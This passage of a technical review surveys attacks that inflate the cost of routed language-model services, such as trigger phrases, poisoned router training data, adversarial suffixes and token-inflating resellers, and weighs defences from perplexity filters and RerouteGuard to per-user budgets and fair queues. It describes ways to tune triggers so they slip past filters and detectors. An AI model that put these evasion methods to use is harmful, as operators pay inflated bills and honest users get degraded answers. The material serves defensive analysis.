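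The similarity router resisted the attack because it has no trained weights that could learn to associate the phrase with the strong model. Adding three odd words to a query also does little to change which past queries it resembles. But the same router was highly vulnerable to the triggers that Shafran and colleagues found by searching, so the paper goes too far in concluding that routers of this kind are more robust throughout their life.

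The experiment also assumed that the attacker could alter 10% of the simple queries, which would take a great many votes on a busy public site. The paper doesn't report results for smaller shares. The researchers edited a copy of the training data rather than submitting ratings to a live site, so this attack, too, has been demonstrated only in a laboratory.

An operator who trains a router on the poisoned data incurs higher costs only once queries containing the phrase arrive. If the attacker sends them, limits on the attacker's account still work. To make other users trigger the backdoor, the attacker needs an intermediary to insert the phrase into their queries, or must choose a phrase people already write, such as a common greeting. The paper tested neither method. The operator would also discover a common phrase more easily, because the router would misjudge ordinary queries in the operator's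 own tests.

### Routers that learn from their own decisions

An operator can also poison a router with its own records. Suppose it retrains the router every month on past queries, the models that answered them and users' ratings of the answers. No published experiment appears to have tested an attack on such a loop, but it could work like this:

1. Triggers send easy queries to the strong model, which answers them well.
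2. The records show these queries as successes for the strong model. They contain no sign that the weak model would have done equally well, because it never answered them.
3. The retrained router learns to send text of this kind to the strong model.
4. It now sends honest queries with similar features there too, and the next month's records contain even more such successes.

A router retrained on user ratings tends to stop sending hard questions to the weak model, because users get bad answers and may rate them badly. If it sends easy questions to the strong model, users get good answers, and the only sign of a mistake is the cost. An attack that trains the router to do this could therefore keep costs high after the attacker has stopped.

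To break the loop, the operator needs to know how the weak model would have answered. It could run both models on a small random sample of queries and train the router only on those. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 queries a day, where strong calls cost 2 cents and weak ones 0.1 cents, doing this for 1% of queries would cost at most $21 a day.

### Suppliers and resellers that inflate the token count

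A company that sells tokens can also increase the customer's bill, and unlike a saboteur it profits directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied how a dishonest supplier could make a model write more than the customer's question needs. They tested five methods on four open-weight models. The simplest adds a hidden instruction to explain at greater length, and the most elaborate retrains the model to write long answers.

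The average answer became between 10.2 and 720.2 times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. The largest increases are a poor guide to likely bills because the questions were multiple-choice and normally got very short answers. No answer could exceed 4,096 tokens, so a 720-fold increase means that the normal answers averaged fewer than six tokens. The most aggressive method was also conspicuous, since a language model acting as judge found only 25% of its answers natural, compared with 97% for the hidden instruction.

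A customer can't tell from one long answer whether the supplier has interfered. Chen and colleagues' test relies on the observation that a second attempt to lengthen answers has much less effect than the first. The audit sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for more detail. An honest service should write much more the second time. A question scores one point if the answer grows by no more than about 60%, and a second point if it doesn't grow at all. The audit adds the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is at least three out of a possible six.

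On models where the researchers controlled the inflation, the alarm rate averaged 85.1% across manipulation levels from occasional to constant. The false alarm rate averaged below 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model given a harmless standing instruction to be helpful.

They then audited 15 live services that sell access to GPT models, and seven set off the alarm. Six of the seven scored exactly three, the lowest score that counts. The four services offering the older GPT-4o mini scored no points, so all seven alarms came from the other 11. The newer models may simply react less to a request for more detail. Testing OpenAI's own service would help to settle this, but the published results cover only third-party sellers. However, different sellers of the same model got different results, which the choice of model can't explain. Chen and colleagues say that an alarm doesn't prove deliberate inflation.

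Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence in the count of input tokens. They sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official services, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three relays reported 4,416 to 4,418. Such a constant surplus could mean that the relay adds its own long instructions to every query, or that it miscounts. The researchers could compare the account balance before and after at only one of the five relays, and it had charged for the surplus.

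Extra billed tokens have therefore been found in real use, although nobody has shown why. The direct victim is the relay's customer, who may be the operator of a routed application. Limits on that application's users can't prevent the loss, because the inflation happens after their queries leave the application.

A router that compares suppliers by price per token could make the problem worse. If a reseller charges half the official price per token but makes answers three times as long, each answer costs one and a half times as much, yet the router would still rank the reseller as cheaper.

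## Detecting altered queries before they are routed

An operator can check each query for a trigger before the router scores it. The check runs on every query, honest or not, so it has to be very cheap. If a share p of the queries carries a trigger, and stopping one of them saves x on average, a check that costs d per query pays for itself only if

d < p × x.

In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 queries a day, a strong call costs 2 cents and a weak one 0.1 cents. If a middleman alters one query in ten, each altered query costs an extra 1.52 cents on average, so the operator can spend up to about 0.15 cents checking each query. If only 100 queries a day are hostile, stopping all of them saves at most $1.90, so the check has to cost less than 0.002 cents per query, about a fiftieth of the price of a weak call.

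### Filtering out unnatural text

Triggers found by random search look like gibberish, which a small language model can detect. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability p_i, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50 on that text. The operator computes the perplexity of a sample of trusted queries, uses the results to set a limit, and flags any new query whose perplexity is above it.

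Shafran and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With a limit of 55, the filter flagged 97% of the problems that carried a trigger made for the similarity router and 3% of the unaltered ones.

A perplexity limit that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-2, and found an average perplexity of 27 for unaltered multiple-choice questions, 39 for mathematics problems and 49 for open-ended questions. A limit of 55 would probably flag many ordinary open-ended questions. To avoid false alarms, they set theirs at about 224, the highest value among their benchmark queries. Judging by the accuracy scores they report, this filter caught about 5% of the altered mathematics problems. On a separate set of easy questions from real users, it caught nearly two thirds of the altered queries but also flagged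 about 14% of the unaltered ones. It caught none of the readable triggers written by a language model.

An attacker who expects the filter can also search for triggers with ordinary perplexity. Shafran and colleagues changed their hill-climbing search to maximise

S(c‖x) − 0.01 × |perplexity(c) − ρ|,

where ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary mathematics problems. Aiming for an average value works better than making perplexity as low as possible, because a trigger with unusually low perplexity would stand out too. With the limit still at 55, the filter caught none of the queries carrying the new trigger for the similarity router.

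To compare filters without choosing a limit, researchers use ROC AUC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen altered query has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Against the new triggers, the filter averaged between 0.66 and 0.71 on mathematics problems, depending on the router. On the other two sets of questions it averaged between 0.50 and 0.55, which is close to guessing.

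Triggers that evade the filter are somewhat weaker. The average upgrade rate across the four routers and three sets of questions fell from 94% to 81%. The similarity router, whose rate on multiple-choice questions fell from 90% to 59%, benefited most, while the matrix-factorisation router hardly benefited. A perplexity filter still has some value if it costs almost nothing to run, because it stops careless attackers and makes careful ones succeed less often.

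Filters did worse on a text-only cascade. Sun and colleagues tried three that cut suspicious text from the end of a query. One used perplexity, one looked for hand-written patterns of odd characters, and one measured the average number of characters per token, which is low for gibberish. These are the results for classifying news headlines, with the attack set to raise costs as much as possible:

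| Filter | Lenient setting: attacks stopped / false alarms | Strict setting: attacks stopped / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 17% / 7% | 62% / 25% |
| Odd characters | 16% / 2% | 25% / 7% |
| Characters per token | 32% / 15% | 79% / 46% |

No setting stopped most attacks without also affecting at least a quarter of ordinary queries. Headlines are terse, so a filter may flag even genuine ones as unusual. In a separate comparison, the filters removed between about a quarter and just over half of the cost the attack had added.

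### Asking a larger model

A capable language model could judge whether each query looks natural, or paraphrase it, which would probably remove a meaningless string. Shafran and colleagues consider both defences impractical because each needs an extra model call for every query. Paraphrasing can also make answers worse, since models are sensitive to how a question is worded. Judging can also fail, because an attacker can search for triggers that look natural to a language model.

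Jin (2026), in *HoneyRoute*, compared large and small detectors on malicious requests in general, not on cost triggers specifically. On 103 test requests, a guard model with 8 billion parameters made no mistakes but took 14.8 seconds per request. A detector built on a model a tenth of that size took 38 milliseconds and caught 92% of the malicious requests, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged six of the 42 harmless ones. Using the small detector first and the guard model only for unclear cases saved little time, because 56% of the requests were unclear.

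Ready-made safety filters did not reliably detect triggers when Zhang and colleagues tested two small ones from Meta. Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, including ordinary queries, and Llama Guard did about as well as guessing. Llama Guard's result is unsurprising because it is designed to detect unsafe content, and a harmless question with a trigger added contains none.

They also had the four RouteLLM routers vote on each query, but triggers still fooled most of them at once. On easy questions, triggers from the hill-climbing search succeeded 99% of the time against the vote, compared with 86% against the Llama-3-8B router alone.

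### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, RerouteGuard (January 2026), is a small detector trained specifically on routing triggers. They built it in three steps:

1. They collected 11,557 questions that all four routers scored as easy, and made a second version of each with a trigger in front. The triggers came from three attack methods, with 50 for each method.
2. They arranged the queries in pairs. Some pairs contained two queries of the same kind, both ordinary or both altered, and others contained one of each. In about half of the mixed pairs, the two queries were the same question with and without a trigger, so the trigger was the only difference.
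3. They trained a small language model to tell whether the two queries in a pair were of the same kind. The training was partly "contrastive": it moved the model's internal representations of similar queries closer together and pushed those of different kinds apart.

RerouteGuard checks a new query by comparing it separately with each of four queries known to be ordinary. It blocks the new query if it classifies it as different from at least three of them. The check takes about 0.009 seconds, less time than any of the four routers takes to score a query.

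Training on pairs of queries seems to make the detector much more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on single queries instead, it flagged more than 85% of ordinary multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. It had been trained on open-ended questions and apparently flagged anything unfamiliar as an attack. RerouteGuard was trained on the same kind of question but was at least 99% accurate on all four test sets, with triggers that weren't in its training data.

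Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. The higher figure may be more relevant to users of the strong model, because RerouteGuard's accuracy was 96% on 11,421 questions that all four routers scored as hard. If none of those questions carried a trigger, its false-alarm rate on them was about 4%.

### How far the tests of RerouteGuard go

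The tests include attackers who know about the defence. In one, the hill-climbing search subtracted half of RerouteGuard's suspicion score from the router's score, so it favoured triggers that scored high with the router and low with RerouteGuard. None of the resulting attacks succeeded, although the same triggers worked at least 80% of the time without RerouteGuard. But the test used only one weighting of the two scores, and another might have worked better for the attacker.

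An attacker who could also use the gradients of both programs succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Even this rate may be enough for arbitrage, which in the earlier example was profitable at a success rate of about 23%. But this attacker needs a copy of the detector, which an operator can keep private.

The R2A attack appeared three months after RerouteGuard, but Tang and colleagues didn't test their suffixes against it. The published detection rate may not hold for R2A, for two reasons. RerouteGuard was trained only on triggers at the front of a query, while R2A puts them at the end. RerouteGuard also takes at most 256 tokens as input. If it ignores the rest, as such models usually do, it would miss a suffix at the end of a typical 600-token chat query. The test questions were much shorter, averaging fewer than 500 characters. An operator could fix both problems by training on triggers in other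 positions and checking long queries piece by piece, but would then have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

### Disrupting a trigger without finding it

Some defences alter every input slightly to try to break any trigger it contains. The operator then doesn't have to decide which queries are hostile, but existing triggers have mostly kept working despite the changes.

Extra spaces, for example, can split a trigger into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. Tang and colleagues inserted spaces into R2A's suffixes and measured the share of queries that still reached a strong model:

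| Router and questions | No suffix | R2A | R2A with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, conversation | 60% | 93% | 95% |
| BERT, difficult requests | 55% | 84% | 81% |
| GraphRouter, conversation | 46% | 73% | 71% |
| GraphRouter, difficult requests | 67% | 83% | 73% |

The spaces made little difference in three of the four cases and removed more than half of the suffix's gain in the fourth. A third router, RouterDC, sent nearly all of these questions to a strong model even without a suffix, so its results can't show whether the defence works. The defender in this test also had the advantage of knowing where the suffix was. A real operator would have to add spaces throughout the query, which might affect the answer.

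Sun and colleagues gave the defender the same advantage when they added random noise to the numbers that represent the suffix inside the model. On the headline task, the noise barely changed the cascade's average cost under attack, which was 22.9 units with noise and 22.5 without it. The average cost without an attack was 13.4 units.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of image processing against the Forced Deferral Attack, which adds a learned border to a picture. Reducing the number of colours had little effect. Random noise weakened the attack only when the operator planned to pass few queries to the strong model. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, worked best but didn't bring the cascade back to normal. Liu and colleagues didn't report testing cropping, which might work better because the border is always at the edge of the picture. But cropping would remove part of honest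 users' pictures, and an attacker who expected it could put the trigger elsewhere.

### What happens to innocent queries

Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of the service's 100,000 daily queries are hostile, and that a filter catches all of them but also flags 2.5% of the others. It flags 99,900 × 0.025, or about 2,500, innocent queries. Only one flagged query in 26 is hostile. The proportion improves as attacks become more common:

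| Hostile queries per 100,000 | Innocent queries flagged | Hostile share of flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2,500 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2,475 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,250 | 82% |

Shafran and colleagues mention that an operator could reject flagged queries or send them all to the weak model. Rejection would leave about 2,500 innocent queries a day unanswered. Sending them to the weak model does less harm, and doesn't affect queries that were going there anyway. But if the router normally sends 20% of queries to the strong model and false alarms are equally common among easy and hard queries, about 500 innocent queries a day that the router had classified as hard would get a weaker answer. If 4% of hard queries were falsely flagged, the number would be 800.

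In this case, the defence does more harm than the attack. Without a shared quota, the 100 hostile queries would have cost the operator at most $1.90 and affected no other user. The filter also moves 500 innocent queries to the weak model, which gives honest users worse answers. This saves the operator another $9.50, five sixths of the total saving, so the filter would still look like a success in the operator's figures.

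False alarms are probably more common for some topics and languages than others. Jin's small detector flagged nine of 30 harmless questions about defending computer systems, and one of 30 after extra training. It also flagged many harmless technical questions in Chinese. A perplexity filter based on GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, could also wrongly flag queries that contain other languages or computer code. RerouteGuard was tested on English benchmarks, so its false-alarm rate in other languages is unknown.

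Sending flagged queries to the weak model would also let a middleman downgrade someone's hard question by putting obvious gibberish in front of it. Removing the suspicious text and routing the rest would avoid this, if the filter can tell where the trigger begins and ends.

The operator could also run an expensive check only on flagged queries. In the example, a second check that costs 0.1 cents per query would cost $2.60 a day for the 2,600 flagged queries, compared with $100 for all 100,000. The $2.60 is still more than the attack would have cost, but the check could spare most of the 500 users a worse answer. The second check can't catch a trigger that gets past the first filter.

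None of these checks would catch a saboteur who asks hard questions without altering them, because there is no alteration to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard on hard questions to make sure that it lets them through.

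## Per-user budgets, spending caps and fair queues

Spending limits work even against an attacker who asks genuinely hard questions, because they depend on a query's cost, not its wording. They determine how much of the harm falls on the operator, the attacker or other users, but they don't eliminate it.

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers denial of wallet in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in its list for applications built on language models. The entry recommends per-user quotas, limits on how many requests one source can send, and measures to stop any single user or request from using too many resources. It also recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load. Falling back to the weak model does this, but it is safe only with per-user quotas. If all users share one quota,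 an attacker can use it up and downgrade everyone else.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also drew on thousands of recorded incidents. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to a summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The new entry emphasises that attackers can cause very expensive computation at little cost to themselves. It treats request limits as insufficient and calls for spending caps and controls that count tokens.

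### Hard stops and alerts

The simplest control is a spending limit on the operator's whole account with its model supplier. If the limit only triggers an alert, other users notice nothing and the operator keeps paying until someone acts. If it blocks further requests, it protects the operator's budget but cuts off all users.

Both kinds are available in late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits*:

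| Control | Applies to | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Organisation or project | OpenAI sends a notification, and calls continue |
| OpenAI hard limit (optional) | Organisation or project | Calls fail until the next month, or until the operator raises the limit |
| Anthropic's own monthly cap | Organisation | Calls fail until the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher limit |
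| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Organisation or workspace | Calls fail until access resumes, or until the operator raises the limit |

Spending can slightly exceed OpenAI's hard limit because the limit takes a moment to take effect. Operators who set a budget some time ago may want to check whether it is a hard limit or only sends notifications. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that project limits had become notifications only and that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed this.

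A hard stop can be worse for users than a fallback, because it may block the weak model too. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a monthly cap of $500 and allows 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2. An attacker who gets 50 answers a minute, each 2,000 tokens long, would use the whole token allowance. With 600-token questions, this would cost about $4.24 a minute and reach the monthly cap in about two hours. The application would then lose access to all of Anthropic's models, including Haiku 5.5, for the rest of the month. Anthropic also limits how quickly an organisation's use can grow, which might slow the attack.

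An operator can avoid a complete stop by calling the strong model from a separate project or workspace with its own lower limit. When that limit is reached, the weak model is still available, but the fallback software has to recognise the error. Anthropic returns error 429 (too many requests) when a customer reaches Anthropic's own cap, but generally returns error 400 at a limit the customer has set. Software that switches models only after a 429 would show users an error when the customer's own limit is reached.

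### Dividing the quota among users

A separate budget for each user limits the loss to the attacker's own account. In the earlier quota example, ordinary users send 1,000 queries a day, 500 of which need the strong model, and the operator allows 600 strong calls in total. Under that shared quota, an attacker who adds 300 queries forced to the strong model pushes between 125 and 200 ordinary queries to the weaker one.

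Suppose that the ordinary queries come from 100 accounts, each with ten queries a day, five of them hard. The operator now divides the 600 calls equally among all accounts, including the attacker's, and rounds down to whole calls:

| Attacking accounts | Strong calls per account | Attacker's strong calls | Ordinary queries displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 100 |
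| 100 | 3 | 300 | 200 |

An attacker with one account gets five answers from the strong model, and the other 295 forced queries go to the weak model. If the attacker spreads the same 300 queries across 100 accounts, three per account, the strong model answers all of them. That displaces 200 ordinary queries, as many as in the worst case without separate budgets.

If each ordinary user's budget covers that user's needs, the others lose nothing as long as

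n × b ≤ K − H,

where n is the number of attacking accounts, b the budget of each, K the total quota and H the number of ordinary queries that need the strong model. The spare capacity here is 100 calls, so at five calls per account the attacker needs more than 20 accounts to displace anyone.

Budgets protect users less well when they add up to more than the overall limit. Anthropic, for example, lets workspace limits add up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applies. One workspace can then use up capacity that another needs, much as one team did to another in the LiteLLM experiment.

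Equal budgets also work well only when users have similar needs. If 50 of the 100 ordinary users have ten hard questions a day and the other 50 have none, a budget of six calls each displaces 200 hard questions without any attack. The operator could avoid this by lending unused calls to users who need more, always giving priority to those who have had the fewest calls. A single attacking account would then get only the 100 calls nobody else wanted. But early in the day the operator doesn't know which calls will go unused, and a call lent to an attacker in the morning isn't available to someone else in the evening.

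The budget should be in money or tokens, so that long answers use up more of it. Before each call, the software can set aside the most the answer could use under the output cap, then return the unused part when the answer is finished. Without this step, a user could start many long answers before the software had charged for any of them.

The operator has to enforce these budgets itself because its users share one account with the supplier. Limits for individuals are more common in products for a company's staff, such as Claude Enterprise, where Anthropic provides monthly spending limits for each member of an organisation.

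### When one attacker has many accounts

Using many accounts to get around per-account limits is called a Sybil attack. If the operator divides a fixed total among all accounts, the attack harms other users, as in the table. If the operator gives every account five strong calls and doesn't cap the total, other users keep their calls and the operator pays for the attacker's. At 2 cents per strong call, the 300 forced queries cost the operator $6 a day.

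If the operator charges for accounts, the fees can cover the cost of a Sybil attack. Five strong calls a day cost the operator about $3 a month, so a $5 monthly subscription covers the full allowance even if an attacker holds the account. A hundred such accounts would bring in $500 a month and cost at most about $300 in strong calls. The operator could use the fees to buy more strong calls, so other users would not lose access to the strong model.

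Many flat-rate services can't follow this rule, because they set their prices on the assumption that most subscribers won't use their full allowance. Free accounts break it completely. On OpenAI's developer service, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, an organisation moves to a tier with higher limits as its total credit purchases grow, so a new account can't get the highest limits just by signing up.

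An operator can also check identity and allow one budget per person, company or payment card, regardless of the number of accounts. This makes a Sybil attack more expensive without charging honest users, but it requires them to provide personal details and excludes people who can't or won't. It also doesn't stop an attacker who takes over existing accounts, since those have already passed the check.

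Raising allowances gradually limits what an attacker can do with newly created accounts. Anthropic may place new organisations in an "Evaluation" tier, with low limits that rise automatically as they build up a history, and describes this as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. In the quota example, the operator could allow new accounts one call to the strong model a day and established accounts five. A hundred new attacking accounts would then get 100 calls, which would use up exactly the spare capacity without displacing other users. Honest new users would also be limited to one call. A patient attacker could open the accounts months ahead and send ordinary queries until their allowances had grown.

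None of these measures helps against a middleman, because the victims' accounts are genuine, paid for and often old.

### A threshold for each user

Budgets limit the number of strong calls without changing how the router picks the queries. Shafran and colleagues propose changing the router so that it would detect users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often and give each of them a separate threshold. The router could adjust that threshold over time to keep the strong model's share of the user's queries roughly constant. They didn't test this possible defence.

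If the router sends 50% of each user's queries to the strong model, an attacker who sends 300 forced queries gets 150 strong answers, the same as an ordinary user with 300 queries. The other users still get all 500 of their strong answers. With one adjustable threshold for everyone, the same attack displaced up to 150 ordinary queries from the strong model.

The trigger still lets the attacker choose which of their own queries get the strong model. They can also get more strong answers by sending easy filler. At a share of 5%, each strong answer takes 20 queries. A customer who pays half a cent per query would pay 10 cents for an answer that costs 2.08 cents directly, so arbitrage is no longer worthwhile. On a free or flat-rate account, the filler costs nothing, so the operator also needs a budget.

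Per-user thresholds can send honest users' hard questions to the weak model. Suppose 50 users ask only hard questions, 50 ask only easy ones, and each user sends ten queries a day. If each user's share of the strong model is fixed at 50%, half of the easy questions go to the strong model and half of the hard ones, 250 a day, go to the weak model, which is more than the attack displaced. An operator could reduce this harm by changing the threshold only for extreme cases, but then an attacker who stays just below the limit can get more queries to the strong model.

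New users are hard to judge from only a few queries. Suppose that every honest user has a 20% chance of needing the strong model on each query. By chance, about 6% of them will need it for at least three of their first five queries, but only about one in 10,000 will need it for at least 12 of their first 20. After 20 queries, the router can tell an honest user from someone who always uses a trigger, but after five it often can't. An attacker can exploit this delay by abandoning each account early or even, as Shafran and colleagues point out, by creating a new user for every query.

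### Fair queues on shared hardware

When the operator runs the strong model on its own machines, users compete for processing time. Most servers handle requests in order of arrival, so one user who submits hundreds of requests makes everyone behind them wait. A fixed limit on requests per minute prevents this but wastes capacity, because a user who has reached the limit must wait even when the machines are idle.

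Fair queuing avoids both problems by deciding whose request to serve next. The Virtual Token Counter, an earlier design that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, describe and try to improve, does this in three steps:

1. Keep a running total for each user of the tokens in their questions and answers.
2. When there is room for another request, take one from the waiting user with the lowest total.
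3. Add the tokens of that request to the user's total.

If output tokens count four times as much as input tokens, a 600-token question with a 400-token answer adds 600 + 4 × 400 = 2,200 to the user's total. The same question with a 2,000-token answer adds 8,600. If an attacker lengthens every answer this way, the queue serves about four requests from an ordinary user for each of the attacker's while both are waiting. Any user, including the attacker, can still use idle capacity.

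Fair queuing, like equal budgets, lets an attacker gain a larger share by opening more accounts. Among 100 busy honest users, an attacker with one account gets about 1% of the capacity, while an attacker with 100 accounts gets half. A queue also controls only which request starts next, so it doesn't by itself remove long answers that are already running and filling the server's memory.

Equinox is based on the observation that two users with equal token counts can have very different waiting times and put different loads on the hardware. It keeps two scores for each user and serves whoever has the lowest weighted sum. One score reflects processing speed and the use of the graphics processors. The other, which counts for more, grows with each request by

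(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × (waiting time + predicted running time)),

multiplied by the user's priority. The server doesn't know the length of an answer in advance, so Equinox predicts it. Compared with the Virtual Token Counter, it processed up to 1.3 times as much work in the same time, cut the wait for the first token by up to 60% and raised a measure of fairness by up to 13%.

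Wei and colleagues tested Equinox on recorded chatbot conversations and synthetic workloads, apparently without hostile users. Long answers could be a weak point in its formula. If times are in seconds and each token takes 35 milliseconds, a 2,000-token answer raises the main score by only about 17% more than a 400-token one, ignoring any wait. This is because the formula divides by a number that grows with running time, which cancels most of the increase from the extra tokens. A prompt that draws a much longer answer than Equinox predicts might also add too little to its sender's score, unless the system corrects the score afterwards.

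Duru, a system from November 2026, is designed for agents, programs that call a model many times to complete one task. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure fairness by how much sharing slows a task down:

slowdown = (running time when sharing + time spent queuing) / running time alone.

They then adjust this figure for how busy the service is, since even a perfectly fair server slows everyone down when it is full. Duru estimates each task's slowdown while it runs and gives priority to tasks that have fallen behind their fair share. Compared with existing systems, it reduced the 99th-percentile adjusted slowdown (the level that only the worst-affected 1% of tasks exceed) by an average of 44.4%. Its total throughput was 91.8% to 127.4% of theirs.

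The tests used recordings of agents doing ordinary work, so they too appear to contain no attackers. Duru defines a fair share as an equal amount for each task, however many helper agents the task starts. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting one task among many helpers, but could apparently get 100 shares by starting 100 separate tasks, even from a single account. An operator would also need to limit tasks per customer. Duru can add processors automatically when tasks become too slow, which during an attack would shorten other users' waits but raise the operator's bill.

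PrefixShield, the system behind Wang and Buyya's memory experiment described earlier, is the only one of the three with published tests against hostile customers. It protects saved prompt openings. Each customer, or group of customers that the operator treats as one, has a balance:

1. PrefixShield deducts one unit for each new block of results that the customer's prompts add to memory. Reusing an existing block is free.
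2. The balance refills at a fixed rate, up to a maximum.
3. When memory is full, PrefixShield removes blocks belonging to customers with negative balances first.

A customer in debt can still add blocks and use nearly all the memory if nobody else needs it. In one test, a single active customer filled 509 to 510 of the 511 available blocks.

Wang and Buyya tested several attacks on PrefixShield and compared it with S3-FIFO, an existing method that favours blocks with a record of reuse. When the attacker kept sending unfamiliar prompts, the victim found 8.64 percentage points more of its saved blocks still in memory under PrefixShield than under S3-FIFO. The advantage shrank to two points when the attacker sent each prompt twice to make it look useful, although PrefixShield is meant to resist this trick by not giving reused blocks extra protection while their owner is in debt. When the attacker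 waited before repeating the prompts, the advantage was 35 points, but only while the debt remained.

Wang and Buyya exclude attackers who can create unlimited accounts and attacks that only use up processing time. PrefixShield would therefore protect users from one side effect of rerouted queries, and would also need a fair queue.

Some cloud companies let customers pay to be separated from other users. Lee and colleagues list dedicated processors for one customer, reserved capacity, priority processing and ordinary shared capacity, all sold at different prices. A customer with dedicated processors doesn't have to wait behind an attacker on the shared ones. Customers who can't afford dedicated processors remain exposed, and they may have less capacity to share.

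### Charging for the model that answers

An operator can make arbitrage unprofitable by charging each user at least the cost of the model that answered, much as OpenRouter bills developers. A saboteur with a paid account then has to pay for the costs they cause too. Charging by the token also covers the added cost of long answers.

This kind of pricing can also make a shared quota unnecessary. An operator who recovers the cost of every call to the strong model has no financial reason to ration them, and one customer's heavy use needn't reduce another's access. But the supplier's limits on tokens per minute still apply to the whole application, so a large enough burst could briefly affect other users.

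A middleman's victims are worse off than under a flat fee. If the service routes between Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a trigger would multiply their charge for a typical query by 80.

Honest users would also pay for the router's mistakes, such as the badly calibrated thresholds described earlier. An operator that charges a flat fee loses money on these mistakes and so has a reason to fix them, but one that earns a margin on every strong call profits from them. Customers could protect themselves by setting a maximum price per query or by choosing the model. A maximum price would mean weaker answers to some hard questions, but only for the customer who set it.

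### Routing on information outside the query

A trigger works because the router reads text that an attacker can write. An operator could instead choose the model by other information, such as whether the account is free or paid, or which part of the application sent the query. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest setting separate quality targets for groups of queries, defined for example by language, region or declared use. For groups where the strong model is essential, they recommend a fixed rule that sends it every query without scoring them.

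A router that never reads the query can't react to a trigger in it, whoever added the trigger. This protects even users whose queries a middleman alters, since changing the words of a query doesn't change the account or feature it came from. But a declared task label is trustworthy only if the application sets it, because an attacker who could choose the label would pick one that leads to the strong model.

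The drawback is that the router chooses between models less precisely. Elbakoury and colleagues consider an extreme case where the router has no information that separates one query from another. The weak model is right 90% of the time, the strong model 99%, and the operator wants an average of 98%. The router then has to send 88.9% of queries to the strong model. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, this saves only about a tenth of the cost of sending it every query.

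A router that uses information about the task can do much better if that information is related to difficulty. Suppose that 80% of an application's queries come from features that need only the weak model, such as translating a sentence or tracking an order, and the application sends the rest to the strong model. With Haiku 5.5 as the weak model, Fable 5.2 as the strong one, and queries of equal length, this cuts the cost almost fivefold compared with sending every query to the strong model. A router that reads the text and sends only 5% of queries to the strong model cuts the cost sixteenfold, as long as nobody attacks it. An attacker could still type unrelated questions into the features that use the strong model, so each account would need a budget for those features.

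An operator can also combine the two methods, using the account type to determine which queries are eligible for the strong model and the router's score to choose among them. If only paid accounts were eligible, opening 1,000 free accounts would not give an attacker access to the strong model, with or without a trigger. But honest free users would get the weak model even for hard questions.
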